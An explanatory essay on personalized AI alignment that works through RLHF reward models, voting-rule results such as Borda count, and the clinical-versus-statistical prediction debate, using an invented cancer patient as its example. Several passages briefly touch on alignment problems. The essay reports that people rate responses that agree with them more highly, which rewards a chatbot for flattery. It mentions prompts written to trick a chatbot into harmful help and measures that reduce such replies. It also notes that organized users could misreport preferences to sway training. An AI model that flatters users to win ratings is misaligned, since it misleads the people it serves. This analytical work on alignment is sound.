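# Can aligned AI systems serve individual values rather than population averages?

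## What it means to align a system with one person's values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes and values. Developers have mostly aligned language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by collecting many people's judgments of which responses are better and training a single model on all of them. Every user then gets a model built to the same standard. Personalized alignment instead fits or steers a system toward a particular user's preferences or values. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for this approach, saying that pooled training serves a hypothetical "average user" whom hardly anyone resembles.

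Consider an invented case. Ruth pastes a scan report into a chatbot and asks what it means. The report shows that her cancer has spread. Reply A opens with that fact and adds that doctors can usually treat this stage but not cure it. Reply B opens by acknowledging how frightening such a report is to read, and reaches the same facts a few sentences later. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people prefer the softened reply and that Ruth belongs to the other 30. (The figures are made up and are no estimate of what real patients want.)

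### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

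The comparisons come largely from paid workers, who see a prompt with two replies and mark the better one. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and others use an eight-point scale without one, but training commonly uses only which reply won. The winning reply may still be incorrect, because workers judge it only against the other reply. Lambert considers it an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values, so even the raw data may not record their own preferences.

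A human judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore now get many of their comparisons from AI models, sometimes guided by a written list of principles. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise but more bias. That bias matters for someone like Ruth because if an AI judge consistently favored gentle wording, its comparisons would not show that some people prefer the opposite.

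The reward model is typically itself a language model, with a small added layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a reply. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives reply B about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the model by minimizing its total penalty across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply that won. If the winner led by 2, the penalty is 0.13; if it trailed by 2, the penalty is 2.13. For Ruth's question, 70 judgments favor the softened reply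 and 30 favor the other. The total penalty is smallest when the model gives the softened reply exactly a 70 percent chance, which requires a lead of about 0.85.

The last step trains the language model on these scores. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write the objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, weighted by a number β. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model is equally likely to give Ruth either reply, the trained model softens the news 70 percent of the time with β at 1 and nearly 99 percent of the time with β at 0.2. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, pursues the same objective without a separate reward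 model.

The score depends on the prompt and the reply, not on whether Ruth or someone else is asking. Developers often have a record of who made each judgment, as Li and colleagues point out, but standard training ignores it and so in effect takes a majority vote.

### The population, the group and the person

A system could aim at the average preferences of the population, the average preferences of a group Ruth belongs to, or Ruth's own preferences. If it aims at the population average, she gets the softened reply. If it aims at a group average, the reply depends on which group it uses. Suppose Ruth is a retired nurse and most retired nurses like their news blunt. A system that groups her with retired nurses gives her the reply she wants, but one that groups her with women over seventy might not. Only a system that aims at Ruth's own preferences can pick up an idiosyncratic preference,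 which is a stable preference that her group memberships do not predict.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compare versions of all three in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used 152 people's answers to a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, ranging from power and achievement to concern for others. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict, and had another model rate the values expressed in each response. The rank correlation between the values in a response and the person's own priorities was 0.131 when the model had no information about the person. Adding age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity raised it to 0.133, and adding the full value profile raised it to 0.292. The best method, which picked out the two values most relevant to each question and used additional training for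 each value, reached 0.522.

The gap between the group and the individual is large, but the comparison favors the individual because the same profile was given to the system and used to judge its responses. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow a description of someone's values, but not whether it could discover those values itself. The tiny gain from demographics may reflect how the model uses demographic labels as much as how little they reveal, although a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, produced the same pattern.

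Psychologists describe this contrast with two terms that the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced. Nomothetic inquiry looks for general laws, while idiographic inquiry tries to understand one particular case. Windelband thought any discipline could study the same object in both ways. Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology, took up the contrast and insisted that each individual is unique. The psychologist Paul Meehl's comparisons of expert judgment with statistical rules later cast doubt on the hope that close attention to a case improves prediction.

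Pooled training resembles nomothetic research, which looks for patterns that hold across people. A 19-value profile falls between that and an idiographic account, which describes a person in her own terms. The profile describes one person, but only by her position on scales that apply to everybody. An idiographic account of Ruth might center on something no scale includes, such as that she has never forgiven her father's doctors for hiding his diagnosis from him.

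### Preferences, values and what hangs on them

A preference is what a person chooses or rates higher in a given comparison, while a value is what the person cares about on reflection. (Lambert warns that in reinforcement learning, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward.) Ruth's choice of the blunt reply is evidence of a value, but it does not show which one. She may want to plan the time she has left, dislike being treated delicately, or just be in a hurry.

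In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without explaining why. It is also unclear whether the ranking reflects a disposition to choose, a liking, or an overall judgment. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons. People evaluate the options under distinct concepts such as honesty or kindness, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. Comparison data record the decision but not the evaluations or the weighing that led to it.

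Ruth's choice between the two replies doesn't show why she made it, and the reason matters when the situation changes. If she wants to plan, she will also want survival figures and a frank discussion of her finances, whereas if she dislikes being handled, a change of tone is enough. A system that has only her choice must guess between these explanations. Writing a person's values down in ordinary language is an obvious remedy, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) finds a weakness there too, because free text doesn't specify what values are or how they fit together.

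People's choices can differ clearly from their values. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much weight individual users give to judged accuracy when choosing between responses, and puts that weight at zero for 16 percent of users. This share depends on a modeling assumption that rules out negative weights. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well with 10 percent of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. Either way, it is hard to believe that so many people would say, on reflection, that they do not care whether an answer is true.

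Disagreements among users also differ in how much is at stake. Many are about style, where the average can be a poor guide. In the same data, a user with average tastes picks a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54 percent of the time, yet 42 percent of users prefer the response without the table. About 46 percent dislike emoji. A wrong guess about style irritates the user briefly. Whether a chatbot should volunteer Ruth's odds of surviving five years, or how it should discuss stopping treatment, matters much more, both morally and practically.

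Gârbacea roughly sorts behaviors into three groups. Tone, length and format are open to personalization. Value-laden topics call for safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. Ruth may therefore get her news in blunt words, but the survival figures must be the same ones anyone else would get. Tone is harder to separate from weightier matters than this scheme suggests. Bluntness looks like style, and Lambert illustrates style with a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation. For Ruth, though, tone may determine whether she understands her prognosis in time to act on it. Matching someone's taste in tables and emoji is also very little evidence that a system could represent what that person cares about.

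### Three tests of serving a person

Saying that a system serves Ruth better than the average does could mean at least three things. The system might predict her choices better, produce responses that she judges better, or act for reasons that she would recognize as her own.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. Researchers set aside some of a person's judgments, fit the system to the rest, and count how many of the held-out judgments it predicts correctly. The count means little without a baseline, and it needs to be broken down by person. In the invented case, a system that always predicts the softened reply is right for 70 percent of people but wrong for Ruth every time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models capture personal preferences, found that even the best general-purpose model it tried, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 percent in every domain. Models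 without any profile of the user still beat chance. The paper attributes this to overlap between personal and general preferences, so part of such a score reflects what people prefer on average.

To get a person's own judgment of a model, researchers have to ask that person. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had earlier given feedback on chatbots converse with four models without knowing which is which: an unmodified model, one trained on everyone's pooled preferences, one trained with weights for that individual, and one personalized through its prompt. Participants rank the models and rate each conversation from 0 to 100. The pooled model is an important control because additional training might improve responses for everybody, and Ruth could then prefer the individually trained model even if it had learned nothing about her. Substitutes for the person's judgment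 are weak so far. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that when reward models were trained to predict human ratings of personalized responses, their predictions correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, and argues that the user should ideally be the judge.

Reasons are the hardest to test. In the modest sense needed here, a system's reasons are the considerations that its response gives weight to and that would change the response if they changed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh come closest to measuring them. Their stated goal is to have responses reflect a user's priorities rather than to predict choices, and they avoid user ratings because a rating mixes how well a response fits those priorities with its other qualities. When 51 human readers checked which values the responses expressed, they found the targeted values slightly stronger than in ordinary responses, by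 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The readers were rating only the presence of a value, so the result doesn't show whether a person would accept the response's reasons as their own.

A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose it infers from Ruth's short messages that she likes blunt replies, because people who write short messages tend to. It will predict her choices about her own scans correctly, but only by relying on a pattern in other people. When she then asks, in the same terse style, how to tell her grandson, the system will draft a message that is brutally blunt.

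High ratings don't guarantee that a system is aligned with a person's values either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people prefer responses that agree with them and overestimate how factual assertive responses are. A chatbot that tells Ruth her doubts about chemotherapy are well founded may get a high rating even if it has no information about what she values. Predicting her preferences accurately does not ensure high ratings, because ranking two finished replies is a different skill from writing a good one.

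Fidelity to someone's values also does not make a response good in other respects. In the value-profile experiment, the method with the closest fit scored lower for the quality of its reasoning, with an AI judge giving it 3.41 out of 5 against 3.995 for the unmodified model. Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.10 to 3.88. Values also leave many choices open. Knowing that Ruth prizes honesty is not enough to predict which of two equally honest phrasings she will pick, and on a bad night she might pick the softened reply instead. A system that anticipated this would pass the test of prediction, but whether it should soften the news depends on whether Ruth, thinking it over the next morning, would be grateful or would feel that someone had managed her again.

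## How training on pooled preferences loses individuals

A reward model that gives the same score whoever is asking cannot represent the fact that Ruth differs from other people. Li and colleagues call the premise behind this design preference uniformity. It requires that, for every person,

P(B preferred to A | prompt, person) = P(B preferred to A | prompt)

Even if developers don't believe this about their annotators, the people who compare the replies, fitting one model to everyone's comparisons has the same effect as assuming it.

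*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the standard that person applied and any lapse of attention. The model cannot separate these, so Ruth's settled wish for blunt news is recorded the same way as a careless click by someone who wanted the softened reply.

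With only two replies, as in Ruth's case, the majority's choice gets the higher score. With three or more, one set of scores has to fit several comparisons that may conflict, so the highest-scoring reply may not be the one the majority prefers.

### Why pooled scores follow Borda count

In a version of the voting rule called Borda count, a reply's Borda score is the average probability that a person prefers it to another reply in the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks replies in the order of their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of replies, and a model that can give each reply any score. It does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes people correctly, so the result holds however much they disagree.

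The reason lies in what the best fit looks like. At the lowest total penalty, no small change to any score can improve matters. Setting the derivative for reply a to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

where both sums run over the other replies c, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a score gap into a probability. In words, the wins that the model predicts for each reply must add up to the wins that it actually gets. A reply's predicted total rises with its score, so a reply with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equality back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

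Suppose 55 percent of users rank reply A first, B second and C third, and the other 45 percent rank B first, C second and A third. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C.

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first reply | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's win shares sum to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's to 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, and C's to 0.45. B therefore wins, although the same majority prefers A to both B and C. The model matches every total (for A, 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10) but gets the win shares wrong in every comparison. Later training widens the gap. If the starting model is equally likely to give each reply and the drift penalty β is 0.2, the trained model gives B about 93 percent of the time.

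B has some merit, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 percent of users put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority, and report the standard complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A committee that had to settle on one reply might well pick B, but people who consult a chatbot separately don't need to share a reply. A system that gave A to the 55 percent and B to the 45 percent would give everyone their first choice.

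### How the method decides the winner

C is nobody's favorite, but how often developers sample it determines whether A or B wins. If they never sample C, A beats B by 55 to 45. If they sample A and B equally often, B wins only when C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled replies. Those proportions may have little to do with what people want. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies can shift the scores.

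Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this could matter using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer, then computed the Borda ranking with the groups sampled in different proportions. Changing the proportions could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Because the study used survey answers rather than chatbot replies and simulated the comparisons, it shows only that ordinary patterns of opinion can produce the effect.

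Before fitting the model, developers often collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority verdict, even though split votes are common in current datasets, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Rounding the votes replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so the same users with the same opinions get A if developers round the votes and B if they keep the split votes. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that other training penalties correspond to other voting rules.

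Borda count also rewards misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 55 percent falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.90, C's rises to 1.00, and A wins with its unchanged 1.10. A paid worker who sees a few random pairs is unlikely to change the result this way, but an organized group of users might.

Real reward models satisfy the theorem's conditions only roughly, because they use the same parameters to score every reply. This can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that when scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank a reply above one that every annotator prefers to it, which never happens under Borda count with unrestricted scores.

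Sometimes no single ranking fits a group's preferences. Suppose a third of users rank reply A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The pooled model gives all three replies equal scores and predicts that either reply in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the probability of such a cycle somewhere in the data approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to be preferred at least half the time against any rival model, handles the cycle by giving each reply a third of the time, so each user gets their favorite by chance, one time in three.

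### Strength of preference and the average

A comparison records which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Suppose 80 percent of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Omitting the grants saves these users a moment, but it may leave a poorer student unaware of how to pay for college. The comparisons favor omitting the grants by 80 to 20, even though mentioning them gives higher average utility (the benefit of a reply, averaged over all users). Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

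Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far users' average utility can fall below the best attainable when a system is trained on pooled preferences. They describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical user". In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and s measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, every training method can fall short by a factor of about s/2, so with s at 10, even the best method might deliver only a fifth of the attainable average. Nash learning does no worse than about this limit. When s is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and the usual penalty on drift can make it far worse. These are worst cases constructed for a proof and are a poor guide to the typical loss.

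Asking people for numerical ratings would solve part of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to such ratings recovers average utility. Yet a perfect estimate of the average can still produce an answer that suits nobody. Suppose half of users want a 100-word answer, half want 500 words, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the length they want. The average loss for an answer of x words is

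½(x − 100)² + ½(x − 500)² = (x − 300)² + 40,000

The best pooled answer is therefore 300 words long, which nobody wants. Its average loss of 40,000 is half that of a 100-word or 500-word answer, but giving each person the length they asked for would bring the loss to zero. The 40,000 is the between-person variance, a measure of how much people's stable preferences differ, and no single length can bring the loss below it.

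This result depends largely on squaring the distance. If loss grew in proportion to distance, every length from 100 to 500 words would have the same average loss. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Average utility is highest for the long and short summaries, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score.

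### Waverers and firm camps

Pooled comparisons also hide the kind of disagreement behind them. If two replies each win half the time, everyone may be wavering and would answer differently on another day, or half the population may firmly prefer one reply and half the other. Personalization could give everyone what they want in the second case, but it wouldn't help in the first. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish these two cases. The same 50 percent win rate could also come from people who have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice.

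Asking the same person the same question twice resolves the first confusion. In either population, two different people disagree half the time. Waverers also contradict themselves half the time, but members of a firm camp never do. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates measures how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. The gap is zero for the waverers and 50 percentage points for the firm camps. A "no preference" button shows how many people are indifferent.

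Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's stable leanings. If people remembered their first answer and repeated it to be consistent, their preferences would look firmer than they are.

Real annotators seem to fall somewhere between the two extremes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that in two datasets with several judgments per item, the judgments often form clusters or opposite poles, whereas small errors around a shared opinion would produce a single peak. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each annotator's answers vary within a theme. Most annotators vary less than chance would predict, but there is no clear line between reliable and unreliable ones. Some of the disagreement in pooled data is therefore probably stable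 and some is noise, and a developer who has discarded the annotators' identities cannot tell how much is which.

### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, and the probability that A beats B is

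Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins about 92 percent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it wins only about 64 percent of the time. Another version estimates a probability for each of several score levels, which allows a distribution with two peaks.

A test of this idea used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The mean-and-deviation model received no labels showing which instruction applied to each comparison. When it was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, the replies accounted for 89 percent of the estimated variation in scores. The figure was 77 percent for the harmlessness comparisons alone and 53 percent for the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data suggests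 that something outside the replies was influencing the judgments.

The spread can help identify harmful replies. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead ranked replies by the bottom 1 percent of their estimated scores, which penalizes replies that some annotators would rate very badly. With the version that uses score levels, the rate fell to 13 percent, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

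A spread of scores, however, doesn't help Ruth much. It might show that people disagree sharply about the blunt reply, which would be a good reason to ask her what she wants, but it doesn't show which side she is on. The cautious ranking that worked against harmful replies could even hurt her, because it marks down any reply that a sizable group dislikes, and that may well include the blunt one.

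The method also estimates a separate spread for each item, so it doesn't link each person's preferences across items. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. The method could show that people are split over blunt scan results and also over blunt talk of stopping treatment, but not whether the same people want both. A system would need that link to learn from Ruth's first answer how to give the second.

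The method also can't distinguish undecided people from groups that firmly disagree if it works from anonymous comparisons, since both populations produce the same data. Even the size of the spread is partly arbitrary because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. They fix the scale by adding labels for whether each reply meets a low and a high standard of quality, but this still doesn't identify any individual's preferences.

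Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep more of the structure by learning a set of complete reward functions. For each pair of replies, the share of functions that favor one reply matches the share of annotators who do. One function might favor bluntness across all pairs. Finding out which function, if any, fits Ruth still takes information about her, and methods that fit each user separately start from that information.

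### When pooling helps and whom it hurts

Assuming uniform preferences does little harm when people are trying to judge the same thing. Li and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for preferences that most users share, such as those for factuality and safety. Suppose 100 annotators check which of two replies states a drug dose correctly, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The disagreement here is noise, and a system that adapted to each annotator's verdict would bring the errors back. Pooling does not, however, correct mistakes that most annotators share, such as trusting whichever reply sounds more confident.

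Pooling can also work for matters of taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across replies and have the same distribution for every reply, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. A reply that polarizes people more than the others breaks the same-distribution requirement. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be the only option when a system has no information about its user, and may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

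When people do differ, the pooled prediction is less accurate for the minority. If a majority making up a share m of users picks the softened reply with probability p, and the minority picks it with probability q, the pooled prediction is mp + (1 − m)q. This differs from the majority's true probability by (1 − m)|p − q| and from the minority's by m|p − q|. Li and colleagues conclude that the error for the minority grows as the majority grows. If each person in Ruth's case is fully consistent, so that p is 1 and q is 0, the prediction is off by 30 percentage points for each person in the majority and by 70 for her. With a majority of 90 percent, it would be off by 10 points for them and by 90 for her.

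The average error across all users falls as the majority grows, from 42 points when the majority is 70 percent to 18 points when it is 90 percent, because fewer users are in the minority. A developer who tracked only the average would see the model improve while its predictions for Ruth got worse.

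## Predicting one person from group statistics

Psychologists have long disagreed about what a population statistic, such as 70 percent of people preferring the softened reply, implies about any one person. Gordon Allport thought it implied very little. In a 1942 passage that Recht (2025) quotes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Allport supposed that 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. He argued that this does not give a particular delinquent from a broken home an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." In his view, that delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could say which.

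The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomized trials, answered this kind of argument in 1952 by saying that if patients were so different that a statistician had nothing to count, doctors could not learn from their past patients either. A doctor who prefers one treatment does so because of what happened to earlier patients, even if only two or three.

Allport described how a case would look to someone with complete knowledge, whereas Hill had in mind people who must decide without it. Nobody who predicts reoffending knows all the causes, and some of them have not happened yet. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, give the example of old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first days out of jail. Allport's point fits Ruth better than it fits the delinquent, because her wish for blunt news may be settled before she types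 her question, in which case the 70 percent reflects how little information the system has about her.

### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl made the argument testable. His 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, considers cases where someone uses facts about a person to predict which of a few outcomes will occur, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert judges from the facts, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines them, usually based on past frequencies. Meehl's thesis was that there is "no convincing reason" to assume that formal rules and the clinician's creativity suit any given task equally well (quoted in Sines, 1970).

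Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining them. An expert can use judgment to interpret test scores, and a formula can use an interviewer's impression that a patient seemed withdrawn, if it is recorded in a standard form. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, add that the data can include statistics on the same individual over time. A formula for Ruth could therefore use her nursing career, her remark about her father's doctors and her last ten choices between replies. Both sides in the dispute could use facts about the individual, but they disagreed over how to combine them.

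Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease in which pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features and then judged the overall severity of the disease. Their overall judgments had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had noticed useful things about each slide but lost the benefit when they combined them in their heads.

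### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offense and his previous record, and simply counted how many of them favored success. Of 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts, only one reoffended, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Burgess also had predictions from prison psychiatrists. Meehl's book, in extracts that *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces, gives these rates of correct prediction:

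| Prediction | Burgess's count | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole will succeed | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| Parole will fail | 69% | 30% | 51% |

The psychiatrists did slightly better than the count when they predicted success and much worse when they predicted failure. They also classed an unknown number of men as doubtful, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone. Recht, using a cutoff of ten favorable facts, reports that the count was right in 86 percent of its predictions of success and 51 percent of its predictions of failure, which would put it level with or ahead of both psychiatrists on each. The size of its advantage is therefore uncertain, but the simple count did at least about as well as the trained experts.

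Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts a larger advantage in information. The task was to predict the first-term grades of 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation based on earlier students. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers as well as further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, notes from a preliminary interviewer and their own interview with the student. For men, the counselors' predictions correlated with grades at .35 and the equation's at .45. For women, the figures were .69 and .70. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the methods, although Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant. The book's reading seems safer because the sample included only 73 men. Either way, the counselors did not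 predict grades better than the equation, despite their extra information.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he selected them, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, so he thought it too early to generalize as broadly as Sarbin had.

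In 1996, Grove and Meehl summarized a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions. These covered medical diagnosis, job performance, violence and business bankruptcy. A study counted as favoring one method only if the two differed by at least 0.1 effect-size units, which is the gap between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent, or between correlations of .50 and .57. (Recht's summary gives half this threshold, five percentage points.) By this standard, 64 studies favored the statistical method, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favored the clinicians. Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify areas where clinicians do better, but the eight studies had no obvious feature in common.

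*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of that meta-analysis, found that formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent, depending on the analysis. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. A separate meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result. By Recht's count, 52 percent of its 48 comparisons favored statistical methods, 38 percent were about equal and 10 percent favored clinicians.

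About half of the 136 studies were ties, so the evidence shows that experts rarely outperform formulas, which is a weaker claim than that formulas usually outperform experts. Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, which covers 75 studies and 4,607 clinicians, found that experience had a reliable but small effect on accuracy, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

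The clearest exceptions come from medicine. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a standard scoring system did. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the advantage may have come from knowing more about them rather than from combining the facts better. A later version of the scoring system outperformed such doctors. Clinicians also had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies, and they never had less. This makes their poor record more striking, but it also makes the few studies they won hard to interpret.

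### The unique person

Many clinicians objected that these results concern groups, while their own work concerns a unique person. In reply, Grove and Meehl imagine a patient whose doctor recommends an operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die during it. The doctor answers that the patient is unique and asks why anyone would want to be a mere statistic. Most patients would consider that answer evasive. Grove and Meehl suspect that the objection persuades people because they assume, though nobody would openly defend the idea, that attention to an individual reveals exactly what will happen to that person.

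Their other example is a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-shot revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other holding five. The prisoner's chance of survival is 5/6 with the first revolver and 1/6 with the second. Anyone in that position would care about the odds, even though there will be only one shot.

The revolver example shows that frequencies can matter in a single case, but it works partly because the prisoner can't look inside the cylinder. If he could see which chamber would fire, he would be foolish to go by the odds. The example supports using group frequencies when there is nothing better to go on, but not when better information is available, as it often is with preferences.

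Grove and Meehl also point out that something unique can still follow general laws. Each explosion is unique, for example, but follows the laws of chemistry. They accept that choosing which group to use is a real difficulty, because a person belongs to many groups with different frequencies. Even so, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, concluded that nobody had significantly improved on his defense of applying group probabilities to individuals.

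### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for departing from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, keeping the 84 percent estimate would be absurd. Each such fact may be too rare to appear in the formula, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

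Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong a fact must be to reverse a prediction. An 84 percent chance that the professor will go to the movies means odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. A new fact reverses the prediction only if it is more than 5.25 times as common on days when he stays home as on days when he goes. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. If looking tired at lunch is twice as common on days when he stays home, it lowers the chance only to 72 percent, and the best guess is still that he will go.

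Meehl's answer to clinicians who claimed to spot broken legs was to compare their record with the formula's. When there are two possible outcomes and the clinician disagrees with the formula, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 20 cases out of 100. If the clinician is right in 12 of those and the formula in 8, the clinician finishes four cases ahead, because they give the same answers on the other 80. Clinicians seldom finish ahead in the studies, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. That is too strong for the studies that ended in ties, where the departures must have been right about as often as they were wrong.

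Grove and Meehl recognize another gap in this argument. Clinicians may disagree with a formula because they notice something special about a case, or because they weigh ordinary facts badly or differently from day to day. Good exceptions could be hidden among these mistakes, in which case telling clinicians never to make exceptions would lower their accuracy further. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement.

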